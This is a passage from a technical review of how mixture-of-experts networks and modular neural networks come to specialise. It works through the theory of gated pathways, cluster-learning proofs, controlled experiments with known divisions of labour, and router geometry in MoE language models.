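With the gates fixed, a pathway (a chain of connections from input to output) behaves like a deep linear network that trains only on the examples for which it is on. Its $\lambda$ is an average over the whole dataset, with the examples for which the pathway is off counted as zero. So, other things being equal, a pathway that is on for more examples learns faster.

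Suppose that two equally common contexts require the same mapping. One pathway is on in both contexts, and another is on in only one. The dedicated pathway has half the $\lambda$ and $\delta$ of the shared one. By the formula above, it would end at the same strength but take twice as long to get halfway. By then the shared pathway would have practically finished, leaving little error for the dedicated pathway to learn from. This is the "race" in the paper's title, and it favours shared features.

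The advantage grows with the number of contexts. Saxe and colleagues consider $M$ kinds of input and $M$ kinds of output, which gives $M^2$ possible routes, all requiring the same underlying mapping. If $P$ routes run through the same hidden layers, the strengths of the outer weights ($B_1$) and the hidden weights ($B_2$) change as

$$\tau \frac{dB_1}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt{P}}{M^2}\, B_2 B_1 \big[S - B_2 B_1^2 D\big], \qquad \tau \frac{dB_2}{dt} = \frac{P}{M^2}\, B_1^2 \big[S - B_2 B_1^2 D\big]$$

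where $S$ and $D$ hold the values of $\lambda$ and $\delta$. With $M = 10$, going from a dedicated pathway for every route to one that all 100 share multiplies the rate by 10 in the outer layers and by 100 in the hidden layer.

Shared features also let the network handle routes it never trained on. Saxe and colleagues tested this with rotated images as inputs and rearranged labels as outputs, using 10,000 combinations for handwritten digits and 1,600 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Once training covered about 40% of the combinations, the network did about as well on the rest as on those it had trained on. This happened only when the initial weights were small. With large initial weights, the network fitted its training data using its random initial features, and shared features never formed.

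All of this assumes that the contexts need the same mapping. Suppose instead that the correct output is $x$ in context A and $cx$ in context B, where $x$ has variance 1. The shared pathway has $\lambda = (1 + c)/2$, and the dedicated pathways for A and B have $1/2$ and $|c|/2$. For $c = -1$, the two contexts cancel in the shared pathway, so only the dedicated pathways learn. For any positive $c$, the shared pathway learns fastest. With $c = 0.6$, it moves towards an output of $0.8x$, which leaves corrections of $+0.2x$ for A and $-0.2x$ for B. On this account, sub-networks that serve related tasks would first learn what the tasks have in common, then specialise in what remains.

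### When a network sets its own gates

Analyses with fixed gates do not show how a network would divide itself into modules. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) study this question in ReLU networks, whose neurons pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so each neuron acts as its own gate. For a given ReLU network, they look for a gated linear network that produces the same outputs throughout training. One always exists, since it can copy every neuron's on-off pattern, but the useful ones have only a few distinct patterns, which reveal groups of neurons that work as modules.

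Their first example has four data points. The first two coordinates are ±1, and the label, also ±1, depends on whether they agree. This is the XOR problem, which no linear classifier can solve. A third coordinate equals the label times $\Delta$, so when $\Delta$ is above zero, that coordinate alone is enough to classify every point.

A network could use two pathways, one for the positive points and one for the negative points, or four pathways with one point each. The first two coordinates of the positive points cancel in their shared pathway, so its correlation with the label is $\Delta/2$. The correlation for a single-point pathway is a quarter of that point's length, $\sqrt{2 + \Delta^2}/4$. The two correlations are equal at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. Below this value the four specialised pathways learn faster, and above it the two shared ones do. In simulations with 128 hidden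 neurons, the ReLU network closely matched whichever set of pathways learned faster. So a network can split a task into cases because doing so reduces the error sooner, even when a shared rule would have handled them.

More realistic tasks produced less cleanly separated modules. In one, the network received an object and one of three contexts, and had to report some properties that depended on the context and others that didn't. Four groups of neurons emerged. Each context-specific group was active in two contexts but contributed to the outputs for all three, so it made errors that other groups learned to cancel, much as the coupled experts did in early mixtures trained with the blended loss. Jarvis and colleagues call this structured mixed selectivity, and find that more contexts and more hidden layers strengthen it. This is evidence against expecting one module per context by default,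 even when the contexts are perfectly distinct in the input.

### How identical experts come to differ

In an MoE layer, the router and the experts have to learn together. In *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) prove that they can do so on data made of $K$ clusters. Each input is a set of patches. In cluster $k$, one patch is the feature $v_k$, whose sign gives the label. Another is the cluster's marker $c_k$, which carries no information about the label. A third is a distractor, the feature $v_{k'}$ of another cluster, with a random sign. The rest are noise. To classify an input, a network has to identify the input's cluster, because otherwise it can't tell the feature from the distractor.

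A single expert scores each patch with some function $f$ and adds up the scores. When features and distractors are equally strong, the expert must get at least one in eight inputs wrong. The argument uses four inputs in which the distractor's sign is the opposite of the label.

| Cluster | Patches | Label | Score times label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $v_1,\ c_1,\ -v_2$ | + | $f(v_1) + f(c_1) + f(-v_2)$ |
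| 1 | $-v_1,\ c_1,\ v_2$ | − | $-f(-v_1) - f(c_1) - f(v_2)$ |
| 2 | $v_2,\ c_2,\ -v_1$ | + | $f(v_2) + f(c_2) + f(-v_1)$ |
| 2 | $-v_2,\ c_2,\ v_1$ | − | $-f(-v_2) - f(c_2) - f(v_1)$ |

A correct answer needs a positive number in the last column, but the four entries add up to zero, so at least one of them is wrong. The noise patches cancel in the same way. Half of all inputs have such a distractor, so the error is at least $1/2 \times 1/4 = 1/8$. This limit holds however many neurons the expert has, but only because the expert scores patches separately and adds the scores. It would not apply to a network that could combine patches before scoring them. Part of what the mixture adds here is a router that can make one patch control how the layer treats another.

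At the start of training, the router's weights are zero, and random noise spreads the inputs almost evenly over the experts. The experts therefore learn from nearly the same mix of data and differ only in their random initial weights, so each is slightly better aligned with some features than with others.

Whether such a difference grows depends on the experts' activation function. Let $u$ be a neuron's alignment with a feature. Chen and colleagues use the cubic function $z^3$, which makes $u$ grow at a rate roughly proportional to $u^2$. If two alignments start at 0.10 and 0.09, the second has reached only 0.47 when the first reaches 1. In a linear expert, both grow at the same constant rate, so the second has reached 0.99. Linear experts therefore become more and more alike, which gives the router little basis for choosing between them. In a cubic expert, the alignment that starts out strongest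 grows fastest, so the expert becomes accurate on the corresponding cluster while still failing on others.

The router learns little until then. When an expert does well on cluster $k$, training raises its router score for inputs from that cluster. The feature $v_k$ appears with both signs equally often, so its effect on the router averages out, but the marker $c_k$ always has the same sign. The router therefore learns the markers, while the experts learn the features that determine the label. Chen and colleagues prove that training ends with almost no errors on new data. Each cluster then has its own group of experts, and the router sends nearly every input to the right group.

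The proof requires more experts than clusters, so that every cluster is likely to be some expert's initial favourite. With four clusters, the chance of this is 62% for 8 experts and 96% for 16. But when Chen and colleagues ran ten experiments with four clusters and eight experts, the non-linear mixtures were nearly perfect on average, which suggests that experts can also learn during training to handle clusters that none of them initially favoured. The table gives their results for equally strong features and distractors. Dispatch entropy measures how mixed each expert's inputs are, from 0 if each expert receives a single cluster to 1.39 if all receive an even mix.

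| System | Accuracy on new data | Dispatch entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One linear network | 74.8% | – |
| One non-linear network | 72.7% | – |
| 8 linear experts | 95.9% | 1.16 |
| 8 non-linear experts | 99.99% | 0.008 |

The linear mixture could represent a perfect solution, but training didn't find it. The mixture still beat the 87.5% limit for a single expert by eight points, even though its experts barely divided the clusters, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence of clean specialisation. In one of the perfect non-linear runs, four experts received one cluster each and the other four received none.

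On real images, the benefit of a mixture depended on whether the data had clusters unrelated to the labels. On the usual CIFAR-10 task of naming the object in an image, a mixture of four experts based on ResNet18 scored 95.3%, and a single network scored 95.5%. Chen and colleagues then changed the task to detecting whether the image was rotated, so the kind of object became a cluster unrelated to the label. The mixture scored 92.6% on this task, and the single network scored 88.2%. They also trained a mixture to classify the sentiment of English, French and Russian texts, and the mixture divided the texts among its experts partly by language. One expert received almost only English and another mostly French, but the remaining two received large shares of more than one language.

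### Finding fainter clusters

Chen and colleagues' clusters have strong markers and the task is a yes-or-no decision. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, extend the approach to predicting a number, with cluster markers that are much weaker than the noise. In cluster $c$, the target is

$$y = f_c(w_c \cdot x) + s_c\, g(w_g \cdot x) + \text{noise}, \qquad \sum_c s_c = 0$$

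Each cluster has its own function $f_c$, while all clusters share $g$ but with different weights $s_c$. With two clusters, for example, one adds $g$ and the other subtracts it. If a single network is trained on both, their gradients along the direction $w_g$ almost cancel. Kawata and colleagues construct cases in which the single network's neurons learn the cluster-specific directions but never become better aligned with $w_g$ than chance, no matter how long training lasts. Once a router has separated the clusters, each expert receives $g$ with a consistent sign and can learn it.

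The router can't do this until the experts differ, which takes a long time. In $d$ dimensions, a random neuron's alignment $u$ with any given direction starts at about $1/\sqrt{d}$ and grows at a rate proportional to $u^{k^*-1}$. The number $k^*$, called the information exponent, is higher for functions that give a neuron less information about the right direction. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $k^* = 4$, the alignment starts at about 0.01, so its initial growth rate is proportional to $0.01^3$, or one millionth. The experts need on the order of $d^{k^*-1}$ examples before they differ enough for the router to learn from them, while the router needs only about $d$. In a simulation with 200 dimensions and eight experts, Kawata and colleagues trained the experts for 3.5 million steps and then the router for 300.

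Kawata and colleagues' training procedure is further from practice than Chen and colleagues' because it proceeds in stages. The experts are trained first, then the router. With the router fixed, the experts are trained again from new random weights, and their output weights are trained last. Kawata and colleagues say the restart isn't strictly necessary, but it keeps what the experts learned early from interfering with $g$. After the router's stage, they also replace top-1 routing with a rule that runs every expert whose score is at least zero, whereas language models with top-k routing run a fixed number. The groups of experts that form for different clusters vary in size, so any fixed number could be too large for one cluster and too small for another.

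### From clean clusters to text

In both proofs, each input belongs to exactly one cluster, and there are more experts than clusters. Neither condition holds for text. A single token can be French, inside an open bracket and part of a contract, so two experts could divide such tokens by language, punctuation or subject. The theorems don't determine which division the experts would learn. In the early vowel experiments, the division depended on the gate's input.

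Language models probably also have many more features than experts, judging by the tens of thousands of entries in Lasy and colleagues' SAEs, so each expert has to serve many features. The cluster proofs explain how an expert gets its first cluster, but not which features end up in the same expert. The race between pathways suggests that features that can use the same computation will share an expert, but Saxe and colleagues derived it for fixed gates.

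The router's input is also fixed in these models, and the markers are there from the first step. In a transformer, the router receives a hidden state produced by earlier layers, which keep changing during training. A marker that separates two kinds of text may not exist at first, or may appear only in later layers. Because a language model's router starts learning at the same time as the rest of the model, it may settle into a division before the useful markers have formed. This would make the long exploration in Kawata and colleagues' proof harder to arrange.

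## Experiments in which the right division of labour is known

No one knows the correct way to divide ordinary text among experts, so when a router's choices look odd, it is hard to tell whether training went wrong or the division is just unfamiliar. Three groups of researchers have avoided this problem by building a known division into the data, so they can score the modules against it.

### Made-up rules and four kinds of gate

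Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data from a known number of rules, $R$. In the simplest version, each example consists of two random numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $c$ that names the rule. The target is

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

Each rule has its own randomly drawn pair of coefficients. If rule 1 has coefficients 2 and −1 and rule 2 has 0.5 and 1, the inputs 1 and 3 should give −1 under rule 1 and 3.5 under rule 2. In a classification version, the network predicts only the sign of $y$. Mittal and colleagues also wrote rules for attention layers, where the rule determines which other tokens to look up and how to combine their contents, and for recurrent networks, where the rule can change at every step of a sequence.

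They trained four models on these data, with roughly the same number of parameters in each.

| Model | What sets the weight of each module |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, because one network receives the numbers and the label |
| Modular | Each module's own confidence score, computed from the numbers and the label |
| Rule-only gate | A gate that receives the label but not the numbers |
| Correct gate | The label itself, so that module 1 handles rule 1, module 2 handles rule 2, and so on |

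The last three models have one module per rule and output the weighted sum of the modules' answers. If the modules are large enough, the learned gates can represent the correct gate exactly. A learned gate that does worse than the correct one has therefore failed in training.

Mittal and colleagues measure collapse and specialisation separately. Collapse here means that some modules go unused. With $p(m)$ for the average weight of module $m$, one of their collapse measures is

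$$C_W = 1 - R \min_m p(m)$$

which is 0 when all modules carry equal weight and 1 when at least one carries none. One of their specialisation measures uses mutual information, that is, how much the choice of module reveals about the rule:

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{\log R} \sum_{m,r} p(m,r) \log \frac{p(m,r)}{p(m)\,p(r)}$$

Here $p(m,r)$ is the share of the total weight that module $m$ carries on rule $r$. A perfect match gives 0, and no relation gives 1. One further measure compares the modules' weights with the nearest one-to-one assignment, and another tests whether the modules' shares of the work change when some rules become more common.

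Suppose there are four rules and four modules. If every module takes a quarter of every rule, there is no collapse ($C_W = 0$) and no specialisation ($S = 1$). If two modules take one rule each, a third takes the other two and the fourth does nothing, $C_W$ is 1 but $S$ is only 0.25. The system with an idle module is much closer to the correct division.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models, using 2 to 32 rules, five model sizes, and five sets of rules with five random starts for each setting. Every training step used new data, so overfitting can't explain the results.

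The model with the correct gate performed best in most comparisons and also learned faster. The modular model with its own learned weights beat the monolithic network, but often only by a small margin. The rule-only gate did better than the ordinary modular model, which suggests that a gate works less well when it also receives the numbers as input. The rule-only gate still collapsed, and its modules matched the rules only slightly better than the ordinary model's did.

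With few rules, the monolithic network did about as well as the modular models and sometimes better. With many rules, the correct gate had a clear advantage, but the learned gates collapsed more and specialised less.

One likely reason is the loss, because these models run every module and train on the error of the blended output. Jacobs and colleagues had found that this makes experts cooperate. The modules also receive the label, so a large enough module could handle all the rules on its own.

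The simplest task even has an exact solution in which no module corresponds to a rule. Each rule is a pair of coefficients, or a point in a plane, and blending modules takes a weighted average of their points. If three modules' points form a large enough triangle, the gate can reproduce any number of rules by blending those modules in the right proportions. For example, if the modules compute $4x_1$, $4x_2$ and $-4x_1 - 4x_2$, then weights of 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6 give $x_1 + x_2$. With 32 rules and 32 modules, the other 29 modules could stay idle. The collapse in the experiments doesn't prove that the trained models found such blends, but the loss doesn't penalize them.

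Mittal and colleagues used generic training settings without tuning them, and left out hard selection and load balancing, which are both standard in current MoE language models. Their results are strong evidence that training with a blended loss doesn't produce the correct division by itself, but much weaker evidence about top-k routing.

### Separate wiring and entangled modules

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied a network of two recurrent modules without a gate. The modules process their inputs over several steps and can exchange signals between steps. In the basic version, each module receives its own image of a handwritten digit. The network has to report one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether they have the same parity (both odd or both even). Each module could therefore recognise its own digit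 and send the other a single bit, "odd" or "even".

Béna and Goodman wanted to know whether structural modularity, in which most connections lie within modules, produces functional modularity, in which the modules do separate jobs. They varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the modules that actually exist. For this network, the usual measure of structural modularity is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1 - p}{1 + p}$$

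which runs from 0 when every neuron connects to every other to 0.5 when the modules are completely separate.

They measured functional modularity in three ways: by training a classifier to read each digit from one module's activity, by removing a module and checking which digit became harder to read from the network, and by testing how much a module's activity changed when only one digit changed. They rescaled each measure so that 0 means chance, and defined the specialisation score as the difference between a module's rescaled scores for the two digits. If the classifier reads each module's own digit with 91% accuracy and the other digit with 55%, the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.5, and the specialisation score is 0.4.

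With 25 neurons per module, all three measures showed only weak specialisation even when $Q$ was above 0.4, and rose sharply only when $Q$ was close to its maximum of 0.5. At $p = 0.1$, $Q$ is already 0.41, but about 62 connections still run in each direction between the modules, and the task needs them to carry only one bit.

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version that used 100 neurons per module, gave sharper thresholds. Two measures began to rise only when $Q$ passed 0.49, meaning that fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction were present. A third, based on which weights the network needs to recognise each digit, rose substantially from about $Q = 0.4$.

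The earlier version also shows that a probe can succeed even when the module it tests has learned nothing. When Béna and Goodman retrained a module's whole output layer to recognise a digit, the layer did very well even if the module's recurrent weights were random and untrained, because the module's activity still contained most of the image and the output layer could do the recognition by itself. They had to put a bottleneck of five neurons before the output to find out what the module had computed.

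In the 2025 study, Béna and Goodman then varied the conditions to find out when specialisation does appear. It required the two digits to be separable. When they made the digits more likely to be equal, specialisation fell, because each digit now gave information about the other. When they replaced the digits with letters and gave each module a different set of letters, specialisation rose.

Specialisation also depended on resources, and the wiring determined which resource mattered most. When the modules received separate images, the number of connections between them mattered most. When both modules received both images, module size mattered most, and the modules specialised once a single module was too small to recognise both digits. This supports the premise that sub-networks specialise only if serving several parts reduces their accuracy, since a module large enough for both digits would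 gain little by specialising in one.

The modules specialised less when they competed to give the network's answer than when they fed into a common output layer. In the competitive version, each module gives its own answer and the network uses the one with the highest score. During training, the error then reaches the losing module only through the connections between the modules. This resembles the selective learning signal of a mixture of experts, but the networks often settled on one module that made all the decisions. That module needed to know both digits, so the labour wasn't divided along the lines built into the data. Béna and Goodman note that a module that makes decisions and one that supplies context are also specialists in a sense, although their measures don't detect this.

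Specialisation also changed while the network processed a single pair of images. With many connections between the modules, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. It kept falling when Béna and Goodman added fresh noise to the images at every step, so that further communication remained useful. When only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialise in it, then separated after the second digit appeared. A score taken at the end of processing can therefore miss an earlier division of labour.

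### Eight languages and a reference router

In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues at Amazon (2026) applied a known division of labour to natural text. They trained small language models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. They chose languages in different scripts so that single tokens would usually reveal the language. The basic model has one MoE layer with 32 experts, four of which run per token, so each of the eight languages can have four experts to itself.

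Some tokens, such as digits and punctuation marks, don't belong to any one language. To find the tokens that do, Falke and colleagues trained a classifier to name the language from a single token, which it did correctly 79% of the time. They had to remove attention from the classifier, because otherwise it could identify the language of a comma from the words around it. Their reference router sends the tokens the classifier recognised with high confidence to the four experts for their language. It uses the learned scores to route the remaining tokens.

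With the best cut-off, which assigned about half of all tokens by language, the reference router gave a lower prediction error than any learned router in the comparison. But when Falke and colleagues assigned every token by language, the model did worse than with learned routing, even though the data consisted of eight separate languages. The reference router gives the best division that anyone has tried on these data, but a better one may exist.

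They score routers on two measures. Let $N$ be the number of experts, $f_i$ the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $f_i^d$ the part of that share that comes from language $d$. Then

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \frac{\max_d f_i^d}{f_i}, \qquad \text{utilisation} = \sum_i \min\!\left(f_i, \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Purity counts only the language-specific tokens. An expert that receives only Thai has a purity of 1, and one that receives an even mix of the eight languages has a purity of 1/8. If half the experts share all the work evenly, utilisation is 0.5. A router that picked experts at random would have nearly perfect utilisation but very low purity, so a good router has to score well on both.

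Falke and colleagues compared 98 configurations. They varied the method for keeping the experts equally busy, its strength, and the balance scope, which is the set of tokens over which expert use is balanced. Balance scope had by far the largest effect. Every training sequence was in one language, so balancing within each sequence pushes the tokens of a Thai sequence to spread over all 32 experts, and Thai can't have four of its own. At this scope, the models could gain purity only by losing utilisation. A full batch of 64 sequences contains about eight per language, so experts can specialise and still be used equally across the batch. At that scope, the models achieved much better combinations of purity and utilisation. All four balancing methods worked well at large scopes.

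Many systems also cap the number of tokens an expert may accept and leave the excess unprocessed, a practice called token dropping. Stricter caps lowered the highest purity that any configuration reached. Without a cap, the models with the lowest prediction error combined high purity with high utilisation. Under strict caps, the models with the lowest error specialised little and strongly balanced the load across experts within small groups of sequences, because only such models could avoid dropping many tokens.

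On the eight-language data, configurations that specialised better also predicted better. The rank correlation between prediction error and a score combining purity and utilisation was −0.80. Falke and colleagues then trained the same 98 configurations on Dolma 3, an ordinary mix of training text, and the correlation between the errors there and the eight-language scores was only −0.28. They attribute the weaker correlation to noise in the errors of small models on such a mix. It could also mean that clean specialisation matters less when the parts of the data overlap and differ in size, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

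A larger test supports the finding about scope. Falke and colleagues trained models with 9.6 billion parameters (0.8 billion active) on 2 trillion tokens of Dolma 3, with balance scopes of 4, 16 and 64 sequences. Utilisation was about 0.96 at every scope, but larger scopes gave lower prediction error, especially on scientific papers and mathematics. Purity in the original sense is undefined for Dolma 3 because it has no known correct division. Better specialisation could plausibly explain the improvement, but the test didn't measure it.

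The same patterns held when the numbers didn't match neatly, with 32 experts for seven languages or 40 experts for eight. But depth had a large effect. In an eight-layer model with an MoE layer at every other layer, purity was low in the first MoE layer under every configuration, while in the last it was higher than anywhere in the single-layer models. Separating the languages in the first MoE layer may help less when later layers can also separate them. A lack of information about the language is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the single-layer models had separated the languages from similarly early hidden states.

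### Conditions for matching the known parts

In the two studies with learned gates, a correct division existed, the model could represent it, and using it usually improved performance, but the models did not fully learn it in training. The first two premises of the specialisation argument, that the data have distinct parts and that the gate can tell them apart, were therefore not enough. Mittal and colleagues' rule-only gate is the clearest case, because its only input was the name of the correct part.

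Falke and colleagues' routers came closer to the known parts under the right settings. Unlike Mittal and colleagues' gates, they sent each token to only a few experts and had a mechanism to keep all experts in use. The studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these mattered more, but work on image classifiers gives some indication. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a hidden layer into four modules, ran only the most active one for each image, and added a loss that rewards confident choices and even use of the modules. The mutual information between an image's class and its module reached 0.65 out of a possible 1.39, compared with 0.04 in an ordinary network divided at the same places.

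When Rossigneux and Haroun kept the extra loss but ran all four modules during training, the modules still came to prefer particular classes, but accuracy fell when only the preferred module ran. The loss was therefore enough to produce preferences, but the modules learned to work alone only when training required it. Natural images have no known correct division of labour, so this result doesn't show that the modules found a correct one.

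Limited capacity also affected specialisation, but differently in two studies. In Béna and Goodman's network, it led the modules to divide the digits when both could see both images. In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, packing more rules into the same number of parameters made the correct division more valuable, but training became worse at finding it. Limited capacity can therefore make specialisation more useful, but the gate may still not learn the right division.

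The experiments also differ in what they count as a match. Mittal and colleagues and Falke and colleagues recorded which inputs went to which module, so their scores measure routing specialisation. Béna and Goodman examined what the modules represent. In their basic network, each module received only its own digit, which is perfect routing by design. With moderately many connections between them, the modules still became entangled, and their activity depended on both digits. Transformer experts have no direct connections to one another, but they could become entangled similarly, because earlier experts contribute to the hidden state that later ones receive.

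## What the router reads, and how it comes to match its experts

The router in a language model receives only the hidden state that earlier layers produce, with no label for the token's language or subject. The usual design multiplies this hidden state by a single matrix that has one row for each expert. This limits how the router can divide tokens among the experts, and it means that each row shares a training history with its expert.

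### What a linear router can separate

Each expert $i$ has a row $r_i$ in the router matrix $W$, and its score is $z_i = r_i \cdot x$. Expert $i$ scores higher than expert $j$ whenever $(r_i - r_j) \cdot x$ is positive, so the boundary between any two experts is flat.

Suppose the hidden state $x$ consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1, and the useful distinction is whether they agree (the XOR problem again). Reversing the sign of $x$ reverses the sign of every score, so the expert that scores highest on $(1, 1)$ scores lowest on $(-1, -1)$. No router matrix can make the same expert the first choice for both. But if an earlier layer has computed whether the numbers agree and added the result to the hidden state, the router only has to put weight on that result.

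The contents of the hidden state change with depth. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a programming context. The two uses shared many experts in the first layer, where the hidden state depends mainly on the word itself, and fewer in later layers, where it depends more on the context.

### Similar states and similar experts

If two hidden states are close together, a linear router must give them similar scores. The simplest bound is $\lVert Wx - Wx' \rVert \le \lVert W \rVert\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$, where $\lVert W \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Proposition 1 of Wang and colleagues sharpens this by separating the directions in which hidden states are large from the rest. Let $\Pi_r$ be the projection onto the $r$ main directions of the data (the top singular vectors of the hidden states). Then

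$$\lVert Wx - Wx' \rVert \le \lVert W\Pi_r \rVert\,\lVert \Pi_r(x - x') \rVert + \lVert W(I - \Pi_r)(x - x') \rVert$$

The first term is the distance between the two states along the main directions, multiplied by the router's largest stretch along those directions. The second is the remaining directions' contribution to the router's output, which should be small if little of the data lies along them.

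The four-expert router from the worked example at the start stretches vectors by 1.73 along the first axis and 0.87 along the second. If all hidden states lie along the second axis, the simple bound allows two states 0.1 apart to differ by 0.173 in their scores. Proposition 1 with $r = 1$ gives a tighter bound of 0.087, which is the exact difference.

Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing every pair of tokens in 16 passages of web text, using the middle layer of each of five trained models. The plots form a triangle because pairs with similar hidden states always have similar scores, while pairs with different hidden states may have similar or different ones. The researchers found much the same for whole passages, using 100 from the web and 100 about mathematics. Passages from different collections had less similar hidden states than passages from the same one, which gives a simple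 reason why experts often appear to prefer particular domains.

From this, Wang and colleagues conclude that similar hidden states are "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. The bound comes close to establishing sufficiency, but it limits how much the scores can differ, and the layer picks experts by rank. If the experts ranked $k$ and $k+1$ have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the hidden state can swap them. Two tokens are guaranteed the same experts only if the gap between those two scores exceeds $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance between the tokens' lists of scores.

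When Wang and colleagues kept only the main 1,200 of the hidden states' 2,048 directions, the first-choice expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth choice changed for more than 40% of tokens. Directions that carry little of the data can therefore still affect the lower-ranked choices.

Similar hidden states are not necessary for similar scores, because an upper bound on the difference in scores still allows very different states to get the same scores. With 2,048 numbers in the hidden state and 64 experts, a state can move in at least 1,984 independent directions without changing any score. The wide side of the triangle shows such pairs of states, and Wang and colleagues note that tokens with different hidden states can activate similar experts. This also fits the account of Lasy and colleagues, in which each expert serves several unrelated features.

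### Whether the representation or the routing makes specialists

Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that specialisation is a property of the representation and not of the routing. The early vowel experiments partly support this, since changing the gate's input was enough to change how the experts divided the data. And in a trained model, the hidden state and a fixed matrix do determine which experts a token gets.

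But the hidden states of a finished model are themselves products of training with a router. Let $\delta$ again be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output $y$, and let $J_i$ be the derivative of expert $i$'s output with respect to $x$. The part of the gradient that reaches $x$ through the MoE layer is

$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i\,J_i^{\top}\delta + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} c_i\,r_i, \qquad c_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = g_i\,\delta \cdot (E_i(x) - y)$$

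The second sum comes from the router. If more weight on expert $i$ would reduce the loss, $c_i$ is negative, and training adjusts the earlier layers so that $x$ moves towards $r_i$. Tokens that benefit from the same expert therefore tend to become more alike in the direction the router uses. Attention and experts in earlier layers also affect $x$, so the equation doesn't give the size of this effect.

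Falke and colleagues' results on languages give a second reason for doubt, since changing the rules for balancing expert use was enough to change how cleanly the experts divided the same text. The representation explains which experts a trained model uses, but the routing helped to produce that representation. Wang and colleagues analysed models that others had already trained, so their measurements can't show how much each contributed. Separating the two would require training one model with the gradient from the router to the hidden states and another without it.

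### A common history of tokens

The router also has to send tokens to experts that can handle them, and Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, derive a reason why the two might come to match. Since $z_i = r_i \cdot x$, a small change to $r_i$ affects the score in proportion to $x$. The same is true of the rows of an expert's input matrices. Let $u_{i,k}$ be row $k$ of $W_{\text{up}}$ in expert $i$. By the chain rule,

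$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = c_i\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{i,k}} = a_{i,k}\,x, \qquad a_{i,k} = g_i\,\big[W_{\text{down}}^{\top}\delta\big]_k\,\big[\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\big]_k$$

Both gradients are a single number times the hidden state. The gradients for the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ have the same form, with a different number. If an expert doesn't run, both gradients are zero, unless a load-balancing loss also updates its router row.

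In the worked example, the hidden state was $(1, 2)$, experts 1 and 2 ran with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and their outputs were $(3, -1)$ and $(-1, 4)$. Suppose $\delta = (-1, 0)$, so the loss would fall if the first number in the layer's output rose. Expert 1's output has a larger first number than the blend, so $c_1 = -0.79$ and $c_2 = +0.79$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the router row for expert 1 moves from $(1, 0.5)$ to $(1.08, 0.66)$, and expert 1's score on this token rises from 2 to 2.39. Its score for a similar token, such as $(1.1, 1.9)$, rises by nearly as much, while its score for $(2, -1)$, which is at right angles to the first token, doesn't change. Every input row of expert 1 also moves along $(1, 2)$, each by its own amount.

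Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, these steps add up to

$$r_i = r_i^{(0)} - \eta \sum_t c_{i,t}\,x_t, \qquad u_{i,k} = u_{i,k}^{(0)} - \eta \sum_t a_{i,k,t}\,x_t$$

where both sums run over the tokens that the router sent to expert $i$. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

The sums contain the same hidden states but weight them differently, so the two rows can point in different directions. For example, if an expert has received $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, weights of 1 and 1 give the sum $(1, 1)$, while weights of 1 and −1 give $(1, -1)$, which is perpendicular to the first. In Chen and colleagues' proof, the router and the experts also learned different features from the same inputs. Large models add another complication because they usually train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate separately and can move weights whose current gradient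 is zero. Ahrac and colleagues accept that the derivation gives a reason to expect alignment but does not guarantee it.

### Evidence that routers match their experts

If the coupling holds in practice, an expert should respond more strongly to tokens for which the router scores it highly. Ahrac and colleagues checked this in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (a sibling of V4-Pro) and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. For each selected expert, they compared the router's score with the sizes of $W_{\text{gate}}\,x$ and $W_{\text{up}}\,x$, which the expert computes without using the score. Higher scores went with larger responses in all three models.

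A token with a larger hidden state could raise both numbers, so a stricter test compares selected and unselected experts on the same tokens. The table shows how much more strongly the selected experts responded, in standard deviations of each expert's usual response, and in how many layers the difference was positive.

| Model | Difference in the size of $W_{\text{gate}}\,x$ | Difference in the size of $W_{\text{up}}\,x$ |
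|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.47 (16 of 16 layers) | +0.29 (16 of 16) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | +0.17 (48 of 48) | −0.01 (13 of 48) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.01 (22 of 40) | +0.28 (39 of 40) |

Only OLMoE shows the pattern in both matrices. The derivation applies to both, so it doesn't explain why Qwen3 shows the pattern in one and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the other.

Ahrac and colleagues also tested whether experts use the information that the router reads. At one OLMoE layer at a time, they removed the component of each selected expert's input along that expert's router row, leaving the choice and weights of the experts unchanged. For comparison, they removed components along 32 directions taken from the expert's weights and perpendicular to that row. In 15 of 16 layers, removing the router direction raised the error by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median comparison did. In layer 13, it slightly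 lowered the error.

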